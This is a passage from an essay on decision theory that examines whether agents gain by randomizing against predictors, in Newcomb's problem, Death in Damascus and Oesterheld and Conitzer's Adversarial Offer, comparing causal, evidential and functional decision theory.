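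The same is true in Newcomb's problem. Flipping a coin gets the agent more than the million only if the copies one-box and the real agent takes both boxes. This never happens if the copies are exact and get the same coin flip, because they always make the same choice as the agent.

Shared coins are also a problem for the attempt to reconcile CDT with the best policy. Cooper and colleagues assume that copies randomize independently, and they use an example about buying boxes to show that they need this assumption. If the copy's chance device always agrees with the real agent's, the best policy in the example is to buy nothing, but CDT always favors buying the box that the copy is less likely to take.

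### Response rules from independent runs

If the copies' coins are independent of the agent's, the simplest predictor runs one copy and forecasts whatever the copy does. The copy one-boxes with probability p, so the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability f(p) = p. This is the mirroring rule, and the predictor follows it without learning p. As before, the agent does best by one-boxing with certainty.

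A stricter predictor might run n copies and fill the box only if all of them take one box, so that f(p) = pⁿ. With four runs, an agent who one-boxes with probability 0.75 finds the million only 32% of the time. Because pⁿ never exceeds p, mixing cannot help, and p = 1 is again best. In another puzzle, Cooper and colleagues have the predictor run four copies and treat any disagreement among them as a sign of randomizing. This test works badly against agents who randomize only slightly. If p is 0.999, all four copies one-box 99.6% of the time.

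As n grows, pⁿ gets closer to Nozick's punishing rule, but no finite number of runs reproduces it exactly. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with two actions, any response rule built from a fixed number of independent runs is a polynomial in p, and that unless it is constant, it cannot equal 0 or 1 anywhere strictly between p = 0 and p = 1. This is because an agent who mixes always has some chance of producing copies that all one-box and some chance of producing copies that all two-box. The predictor cannot distinguish these from copies of an agent who did not randomize. To follow the punishing or threshold rule exactly, the predictor has to examine the agent's probabilities or reasoning, not just count actions.

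### Neal's majority of three

Neal considers a predictor that cannot measure or simulate a brain perfectly. It makes sense for such a predictor to add randomness to the simulation, to represent what it doesn't know, and to run it several times. (Repeating a deterministic simulation would just give the same answer again.) In Neal's model:

- The predictor runs three simulations and forecasts what the majority of them do.
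- Participants know this.
- The real participant and all three copies one-box with the same probability p, and they randomize independently.
- The copies differ only because of this deliberate randomizing, and not because, say, one of them gets distracted while thinking about decision theory.

There are three ways for exactly two copies to one-box and one way for all three to, so the probability of a full box is:

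f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The expected payoff is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives p = 0.999833, so the participant should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. At this p, the predictor fills the box with probability 0.99999992 and is right with probability 0.999833. The expected payoff is $1,000,000.08. Neal admits that a gain of eight cents "may seem underwhelming", but it shows that randomizing can help.

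Let e be the small probability that the agent takes both boxes. The agent gains an average of 1,000 × e from the transparent box. It loses the million only if at least two of the three copies take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e². The expected loss is therefore about 3,000,000 × e², so randomizing beats always one-boxing when e is below about 1 in 3,000. With a single copy, the expected loss is 1,000,000 × e, which is always larger than the gain.

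Larger majorities tolerate more two-boxing. Here are the best mixtures and how much they gain over one-boxing outright:

| Number of runs | Best probability of one-boxing | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $0.08 |
| 5 | 0.994 | $3.87 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $426 |

As the number of runs grows, majority voting approaches the threshold rule, the best p falls toward one half, and the gain approaches $500. Adding runs to estimate people more accurately therefore also makes randomizing more profitable. The gain rises slowly, though, and even with 101 runs the agent gets over $200 less than it could under the threshold rule.

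### What the choice looks like from inside

Neal also asks whether participants would want to randomize once they are deliberating. There are three copies and one real participant, so you are real with probability 1/4, and one-boxing then costs $1,000. If you are a copy, your choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing then gains the million. The advantage of one-boxing is:

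−(1/4) × 1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This formula equals zero at p = 0.999833, the same probability that maximizes the expected payoff. At that p, you are indifferent between the two actions, so you have no reason to disobey the coin. CDT and EDT both give this formula because Neal assumes that you learn about the other versions of yourself from your known value of p, not from how your own coin lands. The mixture is also stable, because two-boxing would look better at a slightly higher p and one-boxing would look better at a slightly lower one.

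Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who can only make one choice. If they always chose alike, the best mixture would not exist.

The formula also shows that the copy argument for one-boxing is weaker with three copies than with one. If every other version of you is certain to one-box, or every other version is certain to two-box, your vote cannot change the majority, so CDT recommends taking both boxes in case you are real. A causal decision theorist who starts out convinced that all the others will two-box therefore does the same and leaves with $1,000. Very little doubt is enough to change this, because one-boxing looks better as soon as p is above about 1 in 6,000. An evidential decision theorist who chooses p by its expected payoff avoids the problem, because choosing a higher p is evidence that the copies have chosen it too.

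Cooper and colleagues prove a general result that covers both cases. If independent runs of the agent can produce the predictor's response rule, and the agent divides its credence in proportion to the expected number of copies in each position, CDT can always endorse the policy with the highest expected payoff. But it can also endorse other policies, including any mixture at which the payoff curve is flat.

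One example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she can be modeled as running three copies of Dorothea and following the majority with probability 5/6. CDT can endorse Dorothea cooperating with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. The last of these has the highest expected payoff, and 0.36 has the lowest of all possible probabilities. So the copy argument lets CDT endorse the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a causal decision theorist will settle on it.

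### Could anyone copy a human this well?

Neal argues that if physics were classical, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule in your body to any precision and calculate what you would do. Quantum mechanics rules this out, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied (the no-cloning theorem). Perfect simulation might also require a room completely isolated from the outside world, which may be impossible too.

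It is still possible that thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure without doing harm. Nobody knows whether this is so. Neal's guess is that a good enough simulation could create a conscious being quite similar to you, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. Their decisions might turn on a detail of a memory, or on the exact timing of a reaction. (None of this protects a program on an ordinary digital computer, which is easy to duplicate.)

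The kind of coin matters here too. Simulating the room might predict an ordinary coin toss but not the output of a quantum device, because two devices prepared in exactly the same state can give different results. With a quantum device, even a perfect copy of the participant would randomize independently, and the response rule would depend on how many copies the predictor runs.

With three runs, accidental errors can also make small deliberate mixtures pointless. Suppose you intend to one-box, but you and each of your copies independently have a 1% chance of taking both boxes by accident. Your p is already 0.99, well below the best value for three runs, and your expected payoff is about $999,712. Using a coin that sometimes tells you to take both boxes would only lower that payoff. You can gain Neal's eight cents only if you slip less than about once in 6,000 times. With 101 runs, you would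 still have good reason to use a coin despite a 1% error rate.

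## Is it rational to pay for a coin that a hostile predictor cannot foresee?

Against Newcomb's predictor, an unforeseeable coin gains the agent less than $1,000, because simply one-boxing already wins $1 million. A coin can matter much more when the predictor wants the agent to fail. If the predictor has already countered the agent's choice, being unpredictable may be the agent's only chance. Decision theorists have mostly discussed this problem through a story about Death.

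### Death in Damascus

In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because the appointment was always in Aleppo. (The story is older, and Gibbard and Harper credit a version in a Somerset Maugham play.)

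They turn the story into a decision problem by adding an appointment book, which Death compiled weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. You die only if the book names the city where you will be tomorrow. You know that the book has an entry for you but not which city it names.

Say that survival is worth 10 and death 0, and let x be your credence that Death will be in Damascus. Nothing you do now can change the book, so CDT values the two options like this:

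- Going to Aleppo: 10x
- Staying in Damascus: 10(1 − x)

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can ignore the probability that the opaque box is full, because two-boxing is better either way. Here the better city depends on x, and x depends on what you expect yourself to do. If you are about to stay in Damascus, Death is probably there and Aleppo looks better, but if you are about to leave, Damascus looks better. EDT doesn't have this problem, because going to either city is strong evidence that Death will be there. Both cities are therefore worth about 0, and EDT is indifferent between them.

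### The merchant's offer

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant who offers to toss an indeterministic coin for you. For a small fee, d, you can let the toss determine whether you go to Aleppo (heads) or stay in Damascus (tails). Death can foresee whether you will buy the toss but not how the coin will land.

Wherever Death is waiting, a fair coin sends you there half the time, so the toss is worth 5 − d, where d is the fee. On EDT, choosing either city outright is worth about 0, so an EDT agent pays for the coin. If Death is right with probability R about people who choose a city outright, each city is worth 10(1 − R), and EDT recommends paying any fee below 10R − 5. At 99% accuracy, that limit is 4.9, almost half the value of your life.

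CDT never prefers the coin. As in the averaging argument, the coin's value is the average of the two cities' values minus the fee, which is 5 − d. Each city is worth 5 if x is one half, and otherwise one of them is worth more. Lu reproduces Ahmed's derivation, which shows that whenever the coin looks better than Damascus, Aleppo looks better than the coin. The coin beats Damascus only when x is above 0.5 + d/10, and Aleppo is then worth more than 5 + d.

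Lu reconstructs Ahmed's case against CDT as an argument with three premises:

1. CDT does not recommend buying the toss.
2. Buying it is the only rational thing to do.
3. A decision theory that fails to recommend the only rational option in this problem cannot be correct.

Lu accepts the first premise and disputes the other two. The second rests mostly on an intuition that is easier to feel in Random Coin, a version of the case from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017). Your life is worth $1,000, the coin costs $1, and Death perfectly predicts anyone who doesn't buy it. Under CDT, buying the coin has an expected value of $499, and at least one of the cities always has an expected value of $500 or more. Yet everyone who refuses the coin dies, while about half of those who buy it live. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would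 refuse.

Two-boxers have a standard reply to the point that one-boxers end up richer. Lu gives the philosopher James Joyce's version, that one-boxers had better options to begin with. The million was already in their box, and they would have done even better by taking both.

This reply is weaker against Ahmed, because the buyers had no head start. Death is waiting in one of the two cities for both buyers and refusers, so they all face the same three options: a safe city, a fatal city and a coin. A causal decision theorist can still truthfully say that each person who died in Aleppo would have lived by staying in Damascus. Soares and Levinstein call this "cold comfort", since those people knew in advance that they would die wherever they went.

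### Leaning toward a city is evidence

So far x has been a fixed number, but an agent who is thinking the problem through will keep revising it. Many defenders of CDT therefore use a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The thought behind it is that you shouldn't settle on an act before using all the relevant evidence that you can get for free, and your own leanings are part of that evidence. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes the procedure in four steps:

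1. Calculate the causal expected value of each option from your current credences.
2. Raise your credence that you will take the option that looks best, and lower the others to match.
3. Update your credences about the world, such as where Death is, in light of step 2.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

A deliberational equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes. Step 2 has to be gradual because an agent who became certain of choosing whichever option looked better at the moment would keep jumping between the cities.

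Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives one of Skyrms's formulas for the size of each adjustment. Let an option's gain be the amount by which its value exceeds the average value of all the options, weighted by your current inclinations, or 0 if it doesn't exceed it. Then:

new probability = (k × old probability + gain) / (k + sum of all gains)

Here k measures caution, and a higher k means smaller steps. Suppose there is no coin, Death is a perfect predictor, and you are 60% inclined to stay in Damascus. Then x is 0.6, Aleppo is worth 6, Damascus is worth 4, and the weighted average is 4.8. With k = 10, your inclination to stay falls to about 54%, then 52%, then 51%. If you had started by favoring Aleppo, your inclination to stay would have risen toward 50%.

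Offering the coin doesn't change where deliberation ends. At equilibrium, every option the agent might still take must be equally good, or the agent would keep shifting toward the better ones. The coin is always worth d less than the average of the two cities, so all three can't be equal, and the coin's probability has to fall to zero. It may rise at first. An agent who is 90% inclined to stay has a weighted average of only 1.8, so the coin looks like an improvement, though a smaller one than Aleppo. Lu concludes that the only equilibrium is to be evenly undecided between the cities and certain not to buy the coin.

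The agent needn't be equally likely to stay or flee at equilibrium. In Soares and Levinstein's version of the problem without the coin, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. An agent who starts out 90% confident of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. At equilibrium, the chance of staying is 50.05%, so almost half the time the agent pays $1 to flee and dies in Aleppo instead of Damascus.

### Indecision as a chance device

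An equilibrium specifies how confident you should be about what you will do, but you still have to be in one city or the other tomorrow. Harper thinks that an agent at this point "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Whenever the agent leans toward one city, his reasoning pushes him back, which keeps the odds even. If someone then forces him to choose, or he acts on a whim, he carries out a 50–50 mixed strategy without a coin.

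Others disagree about how far the equilibrium determines what the agent should do. According to Lu, Joyce lets the agent use any tie-breaker to pick among the options that still have some probability. Soares and Levinstein read the philosopher Frank Arntzenius as holding that CDT determines only what the agent should believe at this point, not what to do. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) attributes to Arntzenius a process that ends in a "mixed" decision. Plommer argues that in many cases this depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

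A similar difficulty is familiar from game theory. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard points out that if a mixed strategy is rational, expected utility reasoning makes every move it might produce rational too, along with every other lottery among those moves. So the undecided agent seems to have no reason to stick to even odds. Soares and Levinstein offer a reason based on calibration. If an agent keeps ending up 50.05% confident of staying but stays 90% of the time, it is ignoring evidence about its own behavior. This explains why an agent's beliefs and habits should match, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to prefer one tie-breaker to another on a particular night in Damascus.

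If Harper is right, the merchant is selling something you already have. Lu treats this as the simplest defense of CDT and adds that you could toss the penny the merchant charges.

But Harper's argument also depends on the assumption that Death cannot predict the outcome of the agent's chance device, "internal or external", even though Death can predict which mixture the agent will use. A whim can feel random to you while following from facts about your brain that Death already knows, just as the sum of the digits in your phone number is fixed before you add them up. This is why Soares and Levinstein call the undecided agent's mental coin pseudo-random. An ordinary penny may be just as predictable if Death can work out the physics of the toss.

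### Schwarz's four cases

Schwarz, in a 2017 blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, separates two questions that the story runs together. Can Death foresee how the merchant's coin lands? And can Death foresee how an undecided agent's tie will break? The answers give four cases, with these average payoffs:

| What Death can foresee | CDT (stays undecided) | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d (buys the coin) |
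| Only the coin | 5 | 0 (may go straight to Aleppo) |
| Only the tie-breaking | 0 | 5 − d (buys the coin) |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When Death can foresee neither, evidential and causal decision theorists both survive half the time, but the evidential decision theorist has paid for the coin. When Death can foresee only the coin, EDT is indifferent between the cities, so it allows the agent to go straight to Aleppo, where Death is waiting. Schwarz therefore counts these two cases against EDT and only one against CDT.

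EDT does have a disadvantage, but this tally seems to overstate it. An evidential decision theorist who ranks the two cities equally also has a tie to break. If Death cannot foresee how the agent will break it, acting on a whim is worth 5, and an agent who considers this option will prefer it to the coin and to settling on a city. EDT does worse in those two cases only if the agent doesn't consider acting on a whim, whereas a CDT agent ends up acting on one without having to list it as an option.

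Ahmed's story requires that Death can foresee only the tie-breaking. Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe they were in that situation, and considers two ways Death's ability might work. Death might use a statistical model of your past behavior, but Lu rejects this because meeting Death is unlike anything in your past. Death might instead simulate your reasoning. Lu argues that the simulation would end up evenly undecided, as you do, and could go no further, because what you do after that seems random even to you.

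The second argument wrongly assumes that Death cannot foresee a choice that you cannot foresee yourself. A detailed simulation could include both the reasoning that leads to the tie and whatever breaks it, such as which city's name came to mind last. If your brain breaks ties deterministically and the merchant's coin is a quantum device, Death could foresee how you would break the tie but not the coin's outcome.

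The same distinction affects attempts to show that EDT and CDT agree after all. One old idea is that you can notice a "tickle", an inclination that already contains whatever evidence the act would give. Once you know that you are evenly inclined, going to Aleppo would give you no further evidence about where Death is, so EDT would also value each city at 5 and decline to pay. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) builds on a recent deliberative theory by Huttegger that reconciles the recommendations of EDT and CDT. In Ahmed's case, though, the inclination can't be all of the evidence. If Death has foreseen how the tie breaks, the way it breaks is still evidence of where Death is, however well you know your inclinations.

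### Why Schwarz finds no equilibrium

Schwarz argues that when Death can foresee only the tie-breaking, CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided either. Deliberation compares each option with the value of the agent's present state of mind, and an undecided agent in this case can be certain of meeting Death. Being undecided is therefore worth 0, while both cities look as if they are worth 5. If Death is a perfect predictor and is equally likely to wait in either city for a buyer, the comparisons come out like this:

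| State of mind | What the state is worth | What looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of Damascus | 0 | Aleppo, at 10 |
| Sure of Aleppo | 0 | Damascus, at 10 |
| Evenly undecided between the cities | 0 | Either city, at 5 |
| Sure of buying the coin | 5 − d | Either city, at 5 |

States in between are also unstable. No state is worth more than 5 − d, because the agent survives only if it buys the coin and the coin lands well, but CDT always values one of the cities at 5 or more. Some option therefore always looks better than the agent's current state, so there is no equilibrium.

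Lu found an equilibrium in the same problem by valuing indecision differently. Under Skyrms's formula, as Harper explains it, the value of a state of indecision is the weighted average of the options' values, which here is 5. Schwarz thinks the average can be wrong. For example, if indecision itself caused severe pain, it would be worse than the average of the options.

The comparison with pain is limited, because pain would be an effect of being undecided and Death's location isn't. Schwarz takes the correlation between your tie-breaking and Death's book into account when valuing your state of mind, but not when valuing the cities. A strict causal decision theorist could object to this difference in treatment. But an agent who values its indecision at 5 while certain that it leads to death is plainly wrong about how things will go.

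Schwarz, who is sympathetic to CDT, finds the lack of an equilibrium awkward but intuitively appealing, and raises the fee to show why. Suppose the merchant wants your arms. Under EDT, you should still pay as long as d is below 5. But if you are confident that you will pay, you are also confident that Death has gone to one of the cities without knowing where the coin will send you. Walking straight to Aleppo then seems to offer the same even chance of survival, and you would keep your arms. Schwarz suggests that people favor the coin because they assume that some option must be rational, and going straight to either city clearly isn't.

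Schwarz considers two responses to cases where no option is stable. One is that decision theory doesn't settle what to do. Harper had already called such cases pathological and was content for CDT to make no recommendation in them. The other is to add a rule that ranks the unstable states by their value, in which case deciding to buy the coin would be best.

That rule concedes a lot to Ahmed. It gives the same answer even when the fee is your arms, since 5 − d is still more than 0, so it overrides the intuition behind Schwarz's own example. Buying the coin falls short of being an equilibrium by only d, while every other state in the table falls short by at least 5. If the toss were free, being certain that you will use it would be an equilibrium, and CDT could allow it.

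### Can risk aversion explain the intuition?

Solomon tests whether people want the coin because it feels safer by comparing Ahmed's problem with the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. If the Frustrater predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, that box is empty and the other holds $100. If it predicted the envelope, each box holds $50. Under CDT, at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so an agent who follows CDT never takes the envelope, although agents who take a box usually find it empty. Joyce had claimed that this case is equivalent to Ahmed's.

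Solomon shows that Lara Buchak's risk-averse version of CDT can choose the envelope. It gives less weight to an option's better outcomes by replacing the probability p of doing at least that well with a smaller number, such as p². Suppose you assign probability 0.5 to the Frustrater having predicted the envelope and 0.25 to its having predicted each box. Each box is worth $50 without risk aversion, but weighting by p² lowers that to 50 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = $31.25, which is less than the guaranteed $40.

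Adjusting for risk aversion in the same way gives no reason to prefer the coin. In Solomon's version of Ahmed's problem, the coin is free and Death cannot predict that you will use it. At even credence, all three options have the same worst outcome and the same probability of the better one, so a risk-averse agent is also indifferent between them. A fee would only make the coin worse. Solomon concludes that the two problems aren't equivalent after all, and that causal decision theorists need another answer to Ahmed.

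Solomon also argues that you should be indifferent between going to Aleppo and using the coin. If you go to Aleppo, your objective chance of dying is either 1 or 0, depending on what Death wrote, and you don't know which. If you use the coin, your chance of dying is one half. That is better for you if your chance would have been 1 and worse if it would have been 0, and Solomon thinks these are equally likely.

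But they are equally likely only if you ignore the evidence that going to Aleppo would give you. People who deliberately go to Aleppo nearly always find Death there, so for nearly all of them the chance was 1 and the coin would have been worth buying. EDT and CDT disagree about whether you may use that fact, and appealing to objective chance doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Two penalty kicks

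Lu defends CDT mainly by arguing that people who want the coin are imagining a different problem. In Lu's example, you take a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of penalties by reading tiny movements of the kicker's muscles and face. Your coach gives you a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick at the last moment and leaves a small scar on your hand. Most people would use it, and CDT recommends using it because it stops the goalkeeper from reading you.

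In the second version, the goalkeeper predicts your kick when you step onto the pitch, closes his eyes, and still saves 99% of kicks. Lu thinks the gadget gets you "nothing but a scar", because it cannot affect a prediction he has already made. Death is like the second goalkeeper, because he wrote the book long ago. On this account, people feel drawn to the coin because they unconsciously treat Death like the first goalkeeper.

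The two kicks do show how much the timing matters to CDT. A causal decision theorist who could commit to the coin before Death wrote the book would do so, since Death would respond to any other plan by going to the right city. The trouble starts afterward, when skipping the merchant looks better by d. (Once the agent has paid, there is no further temptation. The way the coin lands reveals nothing about where Death is, so both cities still look equally good and the agent may as well obey it. With the two-flip plan in Newcomb's problem, CDT gave the agent a reason to disobey.)

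The second kick is a weaker argument that people's intuitions are mistaken. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed, then kickers without the gadget score 1% of the time, and kickers whose gadget he cannot foresee score 50%. Someone who would accept a scar for that improvement may have understood the case well. Lu is right that such a goalkeeper is hard to believe in. That is a reason to doubt the story, but it doesn't tell us what to do if the story is true.

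Lu admits that causal decision theorists will do badly if the problem is genuine and they have no free way to randomize. Lu blames the situation Death has put them in, much as one might blame a demon who punishes anyone who reasons causally. But Death isn't punishing causal reasoning. An evidential decision theorist who walked to Aleppo would die too, and a causal decision theorist who bought the coin would have the same even chance of surviving as anyone else who bought it.

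### Functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein think the case shows that CDT accounts for too few kinds of dependence. They defend functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure, and any copy of it that someone else runs, gave a different output. In Random Coin, Death predicts you by running a copy or near copy of your procedure. If the procedure's output were "stay", Death would be in Damascus, and if it were "flee", Death would be in Aleppo. If it were "buy the coin", Death would foresee the purchase but still have to guess the city, so FDT recommends buying the coin.

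EDT gives the same answer, but Soares and Levinstein think it does so for the wrong reason, because it treats every correlation alike. In their example, a blackmailer who is honest and predicts accurately knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that you have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because your decision procedure's output can affect whether you get the letter but not whether you have termites.

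*Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that Random Coin counts only against the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, and that some other version might buy the coin. Its more general counterexample has no coin. Instead, you can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death is there, you die but then have a conversation with the gods that is worth $1,501 to you, so you end up $500 ahead. If Death is elsewhere, you survive, which is worth $1,000 to you, and end up $1 behind. Either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is. If Death is on the mountain, going to a city gets you $1,000 instead of $500, and if Death is elsewhere, it gets you at least $0 instead of a $1 loss. CDT therefore rules out the climb, and its followers die in one of the cities with nothing. An FDT agent climbs and gets the $500.

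FDT has a gap of its own. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so asking what would happen if it gave a different output means reasoning about something logically impossible. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that they have no full theory of how to do this, or of how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together. The gap matters less if Death runs an exact copy of you. If Death relies on statistics about travelers who resemble you, it is much less clear that deciding differently would have changed Death's prediction, so the argument for paying the merchant is weaker.

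## Can an agent protect itself by being indifferent?

A causal decision theorist who is indifferent between Damascus and Aleppo may not need the merchant's coin, because whatever breaks the tie could serve as one. Death's problem is a poor test of this defense, since the traveler must go to one of the cities and may die even if perfectly rational. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) replace Death with a seller whose customers can always decline to buy and keep their money.

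### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so both boxes contain $3 if she predicted he would buy neither. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. For now, the buyer has no randomizing device whose result she cannot predict.

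Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains $3 only if the seller got him wrong. Her average profit on a sale is therefore

1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25

The buyer loses the same amount. EDT tells him to keep his dollar.

CDT uses the buyer's probability that a box is full before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. B1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so they cannot both be below one half. At least one box is therefore worth

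0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50

or more, after paying for it. This holds for every set of beliefs the buyer could have, so CDT always tells him to buy. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller. He now knows which box he took, thinks it is empty with probability 0.75, and values it at 75 cents.

Two-boxers can say that one-boxers got a better offer in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist in that problem expects the opaque box to be empty and wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play, so nobody can make money from him. In the Adversarial Offer, he hands over money when he could have left without paying. A seller who can predict him also has a motive to set up the Adversarial Offer, which makes the scenario harder to dismiss as something that would never happen.

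Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second version in which the loss is certain. The prediction was made on Sunday, and the buyer will face the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. A causal decision theorist treats his own future choice like any other event he might forecast. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. (An evidential decision theorist who knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay on Monday too, so the trouble comes from Tuesday's purchase.)

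### What an unforeseen coin is worth

The buyer could instead choose between the boxes by tossing a fair coin that the seller cannot predict. If she predicted that he would buy a box, exactly one box contains $3, and the coin picks it half the time, so his average gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If she predicted no purchase, both boxes contain $3 and he gains $2. The coin therefore turns an average loss of $0.25 into an average gain of at least $0.50. An evidential decision theorist, who would otherwise refuse to buy, would buy a box if he had such a coin.

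The seller's advantage depends on predicting better than chance, but she doesn't have to be much better. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + e and puts $X in the boxes instead of $3. CDT is sure to favor a purchase if X/2 is more than 1, so X has to be above $2. The seller makes a profit if (1/2 − e) × X is less than 1. Any prize between

$2 and $2/(1 − 2e)

satisfies both conditions. At 75% accuracy the upper limit is $4. At 51% it is about $2.04, and a prize of $2.02 earns the seller a cent per sale while CDT values one of the boxes at least a cent above its price. A buyer who follows CDT is safe only if the seller can do no better than guess.

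Most people aren't that hard to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, where players want to be unpredictable but usually follow patterns. One online program that predicts its human opponents had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The program watches each opponent over many rounds. A seller with a single sale to make can't do that, but she doesn't need such a large edge.

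A defender of CDT could say that an agent this predictable isn't really following the theory. But that would mean a deterministic program could never follow CDT when the seller has its source code, which the authors find unsatisfactory.

### Breaking ties

By the averaging argument, flipping a coin is never worth more under CDT than taking the better of the two boxes. CDT therefore permits the coin only when the boxes tie, and then it also permits taking B1 outright. Whether the buyer is protected depends on how he breaks the tie, which CDT doesn't specify. A buyer who always takes the alphabetically first of two equally good boxes is following CDT, but a seller who knows this habit will leave B1 empty and keep the buyer's dollar.

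On Skyrms's model of deliberation, a buyer who knows about his habit is still predictable. He would at first expect the seller to have predicted B1, and so prefer B2, but further deliberation leaves him evenly undecided, like the traveler in Damascus, and the same habit then breaks the tie.

The seller can also easily remove the tie by adding a cent to B1 whatever she predicts. A buyer who is sure she predicted a purchase, and thinks B1 and B2 equally likely predictions, now values B1 at $0.51 and B2 at $0.50, so he takes B1 and has no reason to flip a coin. The seller gives up one cent and still makes $0.24 on average if she predicts him with her usual accuracy. The boxes would tie only if his probability that she predicted B1 were 3.01/6, or about 50.17%, and ordinary CDT doesn't move his beliefs toward that number.

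### Ratifiability

Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it is still causally best given the beliefs you would have on learning that you will choose it. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, because it is causally better whatever you believe.

Without a coin, none of the buyer's options pass:

- If he learns that he will take B1, he thinks B2 is full with probability at least 0.75, which makes B2 worth at least $1.25 after its price.
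- If he learns that he will take B2, the same is true of B1.
- If he learns that he will buy nothing, he thinks both boxes are full with probability at least 0.75, so either would be worth at least $1.25.

If the predictor can't foresee the coin, tossing it is the only ratifiable option. When the agent learns that he will toss it, the boxes look equally good and both look better than leaving, so he has no reason to change his mind. A ratificationist, who holds that you should choose ratifiable options, must therefore randomize, and earns $0.50 or more. The extra cent is no longer a problem, because the ratifiable odds now favor B1 slightly, which makes the boxes equally good again.

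Indifference can protect a ratificationist if the seller can't predict how the coin will land and doesn't object to its use. Oesterheld and Conitzer remove the second condition by having the seller punish randomizing.

### Predicting the coin toss and watching it

The seller could follow Nozick's punishing rule and fill neither box if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. Or she could watch him choose and empty both boxes if she sees him randomize. She might see him take out a coin, or detect the brain activity of someone counting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe." Assuming that she always recognizes a randomizer, the average payoffs are:

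| Seller | Buys a box outright | Tosses a coin between boxes | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores randomizing | −$0.25 | $0.50 or more | $0 |
| Empties boxes on predicting it | −$0.25 | −$1 | $0 |
| Empties boxes on seeing it | −$0.25 | −$1 | $0 |

The last two rows are identical, yet CDT treats the two sellers differently.

Against the seller who predicts, no option is ratifiable, because a buyer who learns that he will toss the coin also learns that the boxes are probably empty and would rather leave. But ordinary CDT might now keep him from buying. The proof that some box is worth buying assumed that at least one box contains money, which is false if the seller expected him to randomize. Let r be the probability he assigns to her having expected this. He must then give at least one box a probability of (1 − r)/2 or more of being full, which guarantees a worthwhile purchase only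 if r is below 1/3. If r is higher and he thinks the remaining probability is evenly split between predictions of B1 and B2, he should leave according to CDT.

The seller can counter this by raising the prize. If r is 0.6, one box is still full with probability at least 0.2, so a $6 prize makes that box worth at least $0.20 more than its price. But the seller then has to know what the buyer believes and predict his choice more accurately. To profit from a buyer who settles on a box, she has to be right more than 83% of the time, compared with 67% when the prize is $3.

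Watching whether the buyer randomizes is simpler. Randomizing then causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT values it at about −$1 times the probability of buying. The buyer therefore decides not to randomize, faces the original offer, and buys a box at an average loss of $0.25. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that noticing whether someone is randomizing is harder than predicting what they will choose.

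Even a small chance that the seller will notice a coin toss is enough to make CDT reject it. Suppose she notices the toss with probability s, and otherwise predicts one of the two boxes as usual. Tossing the coin is then worth $0.50 − $1.50 × s on average. When s is below one half, this is better than the average loss of $0.25 from choosing a box outright. But CDT already ranked the coin no higher than the better box, so any chance of being noticed, even 1%, makes the coin strictly worse than that box by CDT's ranking.

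### Hiding the decision to randomize

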